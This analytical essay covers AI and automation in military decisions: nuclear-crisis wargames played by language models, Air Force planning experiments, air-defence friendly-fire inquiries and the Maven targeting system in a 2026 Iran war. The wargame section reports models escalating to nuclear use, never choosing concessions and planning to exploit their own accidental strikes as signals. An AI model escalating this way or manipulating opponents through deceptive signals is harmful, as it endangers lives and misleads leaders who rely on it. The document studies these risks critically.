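Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a model's behaviour in one default configuration is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. But if a sentence or two can more than halve the score, a carelessly worded request might raise it just as easily, and a hurried staff officer would have no score to check.

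### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose their actions simultaneously, and the options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

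At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic nuclear threats or worse | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender in roughly 650 decisions. Models de-escalated only by using less force. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

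Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game, while GPT-5.2 reached that level twice by accident. To imitate misunderstandings and technical failures, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more severe one. Nuclear-level actions had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced, and only the side that suffered the accident knew about it. In one of GPT-5.2's two accidents, it had ordered tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", but the simulation replaced them with a full strategic attack.

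The game therefore shows how a limited nuclear strike could become an unlimited one without anyone choosing it, but not how likely this is, because Payne set the accident rate himself. At a 10% chance of an accident per action, a side that took ten nuclear-level actions would have at least one 65% of the time. Models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that the opponent might now see it as willing to escalate unpredictably.

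GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in scenarios without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances in scenarios with one. (A game against itself counts as two appearances.) Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of those differences. If a model seems restrained in a test without time pressure, a military buyer should still test it again under time pressure.

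The rules explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a side that fell far enough behind lost the game. Under such rules, conceding usually makes defeat more likely. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing its role as the aggressor and the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again".

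But the rules cannot fully explain the models' behavior, since models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, even though one side was slowly losing ground. Payne suspects that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players into a border crisis between two nuclear-armed nations and say they do not know where escalation comes from.

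Payne expected newer models to replace these three quickly, and they have. The percentages therefore describe these three models in a few scenarios, not current systems.

### From playing a leader to advising one

No model advised a human leader in these simulations, so they do not show directly whether a model that escalates as a player would also recommend escalation. There are good reasons to expect some difference. The players had to choose a single action, often as a leader with a reputation to protect, and Payne's models could win only by gaining ground, whereas an adviser can offer several options and does not need to win. The person receiving the advice can also reject it, and the experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's workshop questioned their imaginary assistant closely before they would use it.

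But a request for advice can contain the same pressures. Elbaum and Panter describe an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Russia. The request implies which side the model is on and that the answer should be a show of strength. If the model also leaves out concessions, as the players did, the commander may choose the mildest option on the list without learning that a milder one existed.

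Even partial reliance on such an adviser could change how often leaders use force. Suppose leaders without advice would use force in 20 of 100 crises, and a model recommends force in 60 of them, independently of the leaders' own views. If the leaders give way in half of their disagreements with the model, they will use force in 40 crises.

The models' predictions in Payne's games are better evidence about advice than their actions, because forecasting an opponent's next move is something an adviser would do. On a scale where tactical nuclear use starts at 450 and all-out nuclear war is 1,000, the average prediction error in games without deadlines was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed.

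The worst forecasting errors came near deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakening resolve, and Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration at most. GPT-5.2 instead made a strategic nuclear threat and won. A leader who relied on Claude's forecast would have been overconfident, so a model can give dangerous advice by underestimating an opponent as well as by recommending force.

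A warning in the advice might not help much. On one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" but still made a strategic nuclear threat. A human leader might give such a warning more weight than Claude did, but that also needs testing.

Elbaum and Panter recommend putting human decision-makers into future simulations at critical moments. A direct test would run the same crisis with a model as leader, with human leaders advised by the model, and with human leaders alone. Comparing the model's choices as leader with its advice would show whether it has the same tendencies in both roles. Comparing the two human groups would show whether the advice changes what leaders do.

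### Planning with machine help

Staff planning is much closer to how armed forces now use these tools. In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build planning tools, and military staff try them on simulated problems, such as striking a target or moving aircraft from a damaged base. A larger exercise in May 2026, called MASH, linked several tools.

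| Exercise | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decisions seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions; machine errors "on par" with human ones |
| DASH-2 | Ten plans in about 8 seconds, against three in about 16 minutes | Accuracy similar to people's; 70% of one tool's recommendations valid |
| DASH-3 | Under 1 minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's plans usable, against 48% of people's |
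| MASH | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account | No error rates published |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that in the first exercise, American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Some of the improvement may have come from practice on the first scenario, although a sevenfold gain in speed is probably too large for practice alone to explain.

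In the second exercise, two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a planner 100 hours. At 70% validity, 1,800 would be invalid. Henley, who works in public affairs for the unit that hosts the exercises, writes that one change to the algorithm would have raised the tool's validity above 90%.

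Many of the bad plans would not have been obviously bad. A general described the mistakes to Breaking Defense as subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Finding such a mistake takes expertise and time, which offsets some of the time saved in producing the plan.

The third exercise gave the most impressive figures, reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026). Six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The best tool scored 97%, while human planning in general scored 48%. Using only the best tool's score slightly overstates the machines' advantage. If seven equally good tools were each right 85% of the time and each made 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93% through chance alone.

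Luck cannot explain the 49-point gap, but the conditions might explain much of it. The organisers deliberately gave staff unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, put them under pressure, and had them use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) mentions one participant with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same 20 or so pages of documents, but people forgot or misremembered details. The company behind the best tool had carefully converted every spreadsheet and text into a form its software could use.

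These conditions are plausible, since a real war would also give tired staff unfamiliar problems. But an experienced team working on its usual tasks would probably have scored well above 48%, and a tool with untidy data might have scored well below 97%. The exercise also did little to test the kind of mistake seen in DASH-2, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Organisers added weather effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

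Producing a usable plan is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Errors can build up as software takes over more steps. If each step were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, three steps would all be right 91% of the time, and all 13 would be right only 67% of the time. People can prevent some of this by checking the work between steps, but checking uses some of the time saved.

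MASH was a first test of such a chain. One tool identified objects, another matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and a third generated plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team could complete five or six tasks in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one task had taken a week earlier. The results were still being analyzed when the article appeared.

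None of the published figures covers the risk that a workable plan might widen the war, though later exercises may come closer to addressing it. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes a newer exercise in which the rules of engagement changed as the scenario unfolded. In it, Ohlund says the series is moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer.

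### Possible paths and how often they occur

A single wargame, even an atypical one, can show how a disaster could happen in a way planners had not considered. RAND's game showed that fast machines could draw their owners into a wider conflict. A navy that knows of this risk can look for ways to reduce it, such as limiting what its drones may do without approval in a crisis.

Comparing versions of a game can also show which conditions matter, if everything else stays the same. Lin-Greenberg's games are the best example here, because he randomly assigned players to lose either a drone or a crew. But the result may not hold for crises unlike the kind he wrote. Players might have been less restrained if the drone had been protecting a crowded ship, or if the rival had already shot down five others.

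Wargames cannot show how often these paths would occur in the real world, because designers choose situations that are likely to be interesting. They leave out encounters in which a drone passes a ship and nothing happens, although nearly all such encounters end that way. Of Payne's 21 games, 20 turned nuclear, but that share is not the probability that a real crisis would turn nuclear if leaders used language models.

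Designers also decide how well the machines work. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes how a RAND team added remotely operated and autonomous vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics. Players can discover good and bad ways to use such vehicles, but the vehicles' accuracy in the game is not a finding, because the designers set it. The same applies to the accuracy of warnings in any crisis game where the software is always right.

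The missing rate can't be found in the historical record either. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a crisis between great powers, but Payne points out that the record covers only about 80 years and that some of those crises may have ended peacefully by luck.

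## What accident inquiries show about air defence and early warning

Accident inquiries can reconstruct, sometimes to the second, what a machine displayed and what its crew did with real weapons. Official records only partly support the common use of two sets of shootings to illustrate too little and too much trust in machine advice. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes disregarded correct data and shot down an airliner, but "distrust" poorly describes their behaviour. In 2003 crews of the Patriot air-defence system accepted wrong classifications and shot down friendly aircraft, though one of the launches was unintentional.

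### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship's commander, Captain Rogers, decided to fire on the airliner, and nearly 300 people died. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rogers had known of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision.

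The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner accurately. The airliner answered the ship's electronic challenges with a Mode III reply, which either an airliner or an attacker might give. Early in the flight, one operator's equipment also picked up a Mode II reply with a code that Iranian F-14 fighters were using. He announced the contact as an F-14, and the label stayed. The airliner had not sent the Mode II reply. It may have come from a military plane on the ground, because the operator had set his equipment to challenge aircraft around the airfield and had to adjust it by hand to follow a moving contact.

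When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a second operator began to report that it was descending, although it was climbing and his own display would have shown this. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have read the altitude on his console, but he passed the report on without checking. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he was watching could not show live altitude.

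A psychiatrist and a physiologist who examined the case suggested that the operator was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that didn't fit. Moore County Airport's popular history *Today in Aviation History* instead says that Rogers asked about the contact using a track number that the computer had since reassigned to a descending American jet, so the crew's answer correctly described the jet rather than the contact. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the investigators had failed to reconcile the reports of a descent with the recorded data. Three other crew members had supported those reports, but Crowe could not tell whether they had done so independently.

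The crew gave too much weight to one stray electronic reply and too little to an altitude reading that the key officers did not check. This isn't algorithm aversion, because nobody in these accounts decided that Aegis was wrong.

Crowe and General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still attack. He added that without the F-14 label the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have done the same thing. If he was right, a better altitude display would not have saved the airliner, because the crew was treating an unknown aircraft as an enemy until proven otherwise.

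In 1987 the USS Stark failed to engage an Iraqi jet that then attacked and hit it. The Navy afterwards gave its commanders revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. Even so, the evidence on 3 July 1988 allowed the conclusion that Iran Air Flight 655 was not hostile. The crew of the nearby frigate Sides reached that conclusion seconds before the USS Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

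### The Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Patriot crew sent the aircraft a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

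The Tornado was silent because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the simpler code shared by all coalition aircraft, so the battery could not use it. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and saw little of the wider air picture.

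Patriot's software already used the lack of an IFF reply in classifying a contact, so the missing reply had helped to produce the label. The two probably looked like separate pieces of evidence, but an officer who gives both full weight counts the missing reply twice, which is correlation neglect with a single sensor.

The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given little attention to recognising false alarms. This is the clearest case in the official record of people accepting a machine's wrong classification, although the crew had almost no way to discover the error in the time available.

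The British and American inquiries shared their evidence but emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story on the American findings, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the routes planners gave returning aircraft. Fixing the transponder would address the cause in the American account, but the British findings would also require changes to the software and training.

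### A launch that nobody intended

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready. In April 2003, a battery operating this way shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported the official finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile.

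John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference had created a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

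According to Hawley, the officer believed a false track but did not accept a recommendation to fire. He thought he still had a decision to make. The experiments on automation bias, in which people choose whether to follow advice, do not cover this kind of error. Commanders had added the standby setting to give people more control, but it helped only if everyone remembered which mode the batteries were in.

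### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The Army had reason to expect such accidents. Hawley reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and trainers did not tell operators about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had encouraged the belief that the system would not make such mistakes. Twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

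The design also made supervision difficult. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to confuse with the enemy. The mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way. In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against using the mode, and an Army investigator later told him he had predicted everything that went wrong in Iraq.

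Two of the 11 American Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18%. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so there was about one such shooting per 20,500 sorties. The first rate indicates how far a commander could trust a decision to engage, and the second indicates the risk Patriot posed to a pilot on a single flight. An inquiry that reported only one of these rates could make the system look either very dangerous or nearly perfect.

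The Defense Science Board also judged that Patriot had succeeded against at least eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, and probably against the ninth. After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a unit to ask. No more missiles came, so nobody learned whether the new rule would have prevented accidental engagements but also caused units to miss missiles they would otherwise have engaged.

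### The comparison of Patriot and Aegis

Crews can set both Patriot and Aegis either to advise or to fire unless stopped. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that differences in doctrine, training and staffing led the Army to use Patriot very differently from how the Navy used Aegis. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on each identification, and a 1991 training manual warned them that IFF equipment might be faulty. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's as biased towards people, and they treat the Vincennes as a failure caused by the Navy's bias.

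The argument is convincing for Patriot, where the British board, Hawley and the Defense Science Board all found that crews had learned to trust the software. It is weaker for Aegis, because the sources disagree about what the system told the crew. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that the contact was not an F-14. He had an interest in defending the crew, but if he was right, Aegis gave them the correct altitude but no correct identification that they could have rejected.

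The Navy manual warns that IFF may fail, but it also tells crews who are short of time to treat a contact that has not given the correct reply as an enemy. It therefore relies on equipment more than the comparison suggests. A Tornado with a dead transponder would also have been in danger from a ship that followed this advice.

The comparison also rests on one Navy accident and two Army accidents. The Navy and Army cases were 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats. The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar automation differently, but it can't separate the effect of doctrine from the effects of mission, equipment and chance.

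### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

A more recent Aegis accident looks much more like the Tornado case. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived. The missile fired at the second passed a plane length or two behind it. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes how the ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles fired by Houthi forces in Yemen.

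The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had the same problem and had been down for about three hours that evening. Observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and did not know the IFF was faulty. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

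That belief changed what a missing IFF reply meant. In an invented example, a crew puts the odds that an unknown contact is hostile at 1 to 10 and assumes that a hostile contact never gives a correct reply. If the IFF misses one friendly aircraft in 50, a missing reply multiplies the odds by 50 and raises the probability of hostility to 83%. If a fault makes the IFF miss half of all friendly aircraft, a missing reply only doubles the odds, and the probability is 17%. Two shifts could therefore look at the same screen and reasonably reach opposite conclusions if only one had been told about the fault.

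Other safeguards were weak that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead had problems. The ship had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and was still getting used to working with its carrier. Elsewhere in the group, a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a contact that others had labelled a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible for ordering a ceasefire did not order one for almost five minutes.

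The inquiry's one clear benefit was exposing an IFF software fault that a laboratory experiment with a working simulator would not have found. Navy officials told reporters that the fault affected other ships as well, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

In each of the four shootings, evidence against the crew's belief existed or was within reach:

| Shooting | Mistaken belief | What could have corrected it | Why it did not |
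|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | A fighter was descending to attack | The altitude on the officers' own consoles | The officers trusted a colleague's report |
| Tornado, 2003 | A missile was approaching | A few more seconds of tracking, or a better link to other units | The crew had learned to fire early, and its equipment was in transit |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The launchers would wait for an order | The batteries' mode setting | The officer did not know or had forgotten it |
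| F/A-18, 2024 | Missiles were approaching | The known fault in the IFF | Nobody had told the new shift |

The inquiries therefore give strong examples of misplaced trust in equipment, but no clear example of algorithm aversion.

### What Petrov knew in 1983

Doubt about a machine prevented harm in September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning computer reported an American missile launch. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests that people who want a "human in the loop" on nuclear decisions are imagining someone like him.

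In interviews years later, Petrov said that the system had reported five missiles, and that he did not believe the United States would start a nuclear war with so few. He also considered the new system unreliable, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds onto a satellite's sensors set off the alarm.

Petrov's most useful knowledge was about how an enemy would behave, which the satellite could not measure. If a false alarm is 50 times as likely as a real attack to show only five missiles, then seeing only five cuts the odds of an attack by a factor of 50. The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence at first, because the radars could detect missiles only later in flight. Petrov's distrust of the system also mattered, because it let him consider another explanation for a warning that the computer presented as reliable.

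The Vincennes's officers also used information that did not come from their sensors, and it misled them. They knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and they had intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. These facts made an attack more plausible in general but were weak evidence that this particular aircraft was attacking. A person in charge will not necessarily consider whether a warning looks like a real attack, as Petrov did. The operator on the Vincennes apparently saw an attack because he expected one.

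Petrov's reasoning could also have failed, because a small real launch, whether accidental or meant to destroy the Soviet leadership before a larger attack, would have looked much like the false alarm. Accounts of his thinking rely largely on his own recollections rather than a published inquiry, so the case suggests that outside knowledge can correct a machine but is weaker evidence of how often it does.

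### Hindsight and the missing successes

An investigator who knows that a contact was friendly can easily find the clues that a crew missed. Hawley thinks this happened after the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, when an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the Patriot crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

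The Navy has also judged similar mistakes by different standards. Crowe defended Rogers by referring to "what was in his mind at the time". The Gettysburg's investigators called its captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available". Both captains acted on false information from their own teams. Under the second standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted against Rogers. A finding that a captain acted reasonably may therefore depend as much on the investigators' standard as on the captain's conduct.

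Governments usually investigate their own forces and do not publish everything. The US Navy removed the names of those responsible for the Gettysburg shooting and any punishments they received. In January 2020, Iran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iran blamed a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without approval, but Canada rejected the Iranian report as incomplete.

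Other recent cases are too thinly documented to explain. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. According to *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026), a preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting". The Pentagon has just replaced the term "friendly fire" with that phrase, so it does not identify a cause. Nobody outside the investigation can yet say whether software gave bad advice, a pilot ignored good advice, or neither.

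The most serious gap is that inquiries only follow accidents. Suppose air-defence crews overrule their systems 100 times in a year and are right 98 times. The two mistakes may lead to long public reports, while the 98 correct decisions, which spare friendly aircraft, leave at most a brief log entry. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that overruling the machine is dangerous. Inquiries also miss cases in which crews accept correct advice. The Houthis had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times before the Gettysburg's mistake, but no comparable public investigation examined how well Aegis had advised the crews that defended themselves.

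Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot's automatic mode nearly caused friendly-fire accidents in the 1991 war. Nobody outside the Army can tell from these reports how many near-accidents there were, or whether a person or luck prevented each accident. Ships such as the Vincennes already record sensor data and operators' actions at their consoles. If navies also studied those recordings after uneventful encounters, they could compare how often crews corrected the machine's errors with how often crews were wrong when the machine was right.

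## How targeting systems have performed in recent wars

American and Israeli forces have used decision-support systems to help choose thousands of targets in recent wars, but hardly any of the resulting strikes led to a published inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from officials' speeches and journalists' anonymous sources. Nobody has published evidence that settles what part the software played in even the best-known mistake, the bombing of an Iranian school in February 2026.

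### Maven in the war against Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. The company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. Maven then proposes a unit to strike each target, a direction of attack and a weapon. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

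Maven began using Claude, Anthropic's large language model, in late 2024. Accounts of what Claude did in the war differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarised documents while Maven suggested targets. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and had recruited OpenAI and others. A good record of Maven's accuracy in February would therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy with a different model.

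American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. That is about one target every 86 seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 American targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, including over 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air-defence sites. This pace shows how many checks the staff had to finish by a fixed date, but not how long anyone spent on each one, because planners had prepared much of the target list in advance. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control of targeting decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

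Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, praised the AI tools in March for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". By July he was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that decision support can widen a war by ending the shortage of targets. The return of the shortage within five months could mean they were wrong. It could also support their argument, because American forces had by then struck nearly everything they had listed, which is the outcome Shany and Shereshevsky fear. Knowing how many targets commanders declined would help decide between these readings, but no public source gives the number.

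The speed of the strikes did not end the war either, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The target was a Revolutionary Guard base next door, and American records still listed the school building as part of it.

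Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base on the same grounds. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 appear to show many people playing in the yard. These dates come from a CNN investigation, which Yuan (2026) summarised for Xinhua, China's state news agency.

At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder, which cites the Los Angeles Times. The analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official database that planners use to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

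The New York Times found that planners relied on imagery that was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, three years after the fence appeared, so its age cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone who looked closely could probably have seen the fence. Albergotti's sources say that officials failed to recognise the changes, and that a reviewer would have had little reason to doubt the label without comparing newer photographs with older ones.

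The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Even so, both systems displayed warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three sources told CNN (2026) that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved some of the strikes, including the one on the school.

The reported reason, according to Yuan's summary, is that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly just before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts had too little time to update every record, so they began with what could most directly threaten American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left less urgent sites for later, and some of those sites' records were ten years old when the war began.

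Updating information on the launchers first made sense because they move and can kill, but it did not justify striking sites that analysts had not yet checked. Buildings stay in place, so waiting a week to check one would usually have done little harm. If a basic check took 15 minutes, 1,000 targets would need 250 hours, or about 31 analysts for one eight-hour day. A command that could not spare 31 analysts could have left the unchecked buildings off the first day's list.

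The shortage of reviewers had built up over many years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could already barely find people to do it in 2017. The Wall Street Journal warned that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. Shanahan still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step for this, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip that step on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab.

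### What part the software played

Within two weeks of the strike, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, agree. They say the base would have been on a target list people had compiled over decades, whereas the military's AI tools mostly help find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI probably would not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

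Other accounts give the software a larger role. Klare describes a preliminary US Central Command assessment, which found that the maps did not show the site had become a school and that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Klare still calls AI's role unclear. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the former officials he interviewed thought the software had largely done what its makers intended.

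These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a person could have left the wrong record in the target database and Maven could then have put it on a list. Albergotti's claim that AI would have avoided the mistake is true only of a system that searches beyond that database, since software that reads only the database repeats its errors. His sources say that the military had software that could find changes by comparing satellite images, but that reviewers normally requested it only after noticing something odd, so a building that nobody found odd would not normally have been checked this way.

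Whether the missile would have hit the school without Maven is harder to judge. If the base had been on the list for years, planners working by hand might have struck it too. But they would have worked through the list more slowly, and analysts might have reviewed the old record before the strike. Maven's logs could help answer this if they record whether the software recommended or ranked the site, whether the warning about old data appeared next to the recommendation, and how long the approving officer looked at it.

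The warnings also make Minab hard to classify as automation bias. If CNN's sources are right, the databases displayed correct advice to update the records before using them, and commanders rejected it. "Algorithm aversion" does not fit either, because they apparently rejected the advice because they were in a hurry. The warnings may also have been too general to help much. If they applied to much of the list, they gave a hurried reviewer little guidance. A warning limited to buildings not checked since 2019 would have shown the reviewer where to start.

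### The death toll and the missing findings

Published death tolls for the school differ. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reports 168 deaths in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026).

| Source | Published | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti | March 2026 | More than 150 |
| Klare | May 2026 | Over 170, mostly students |
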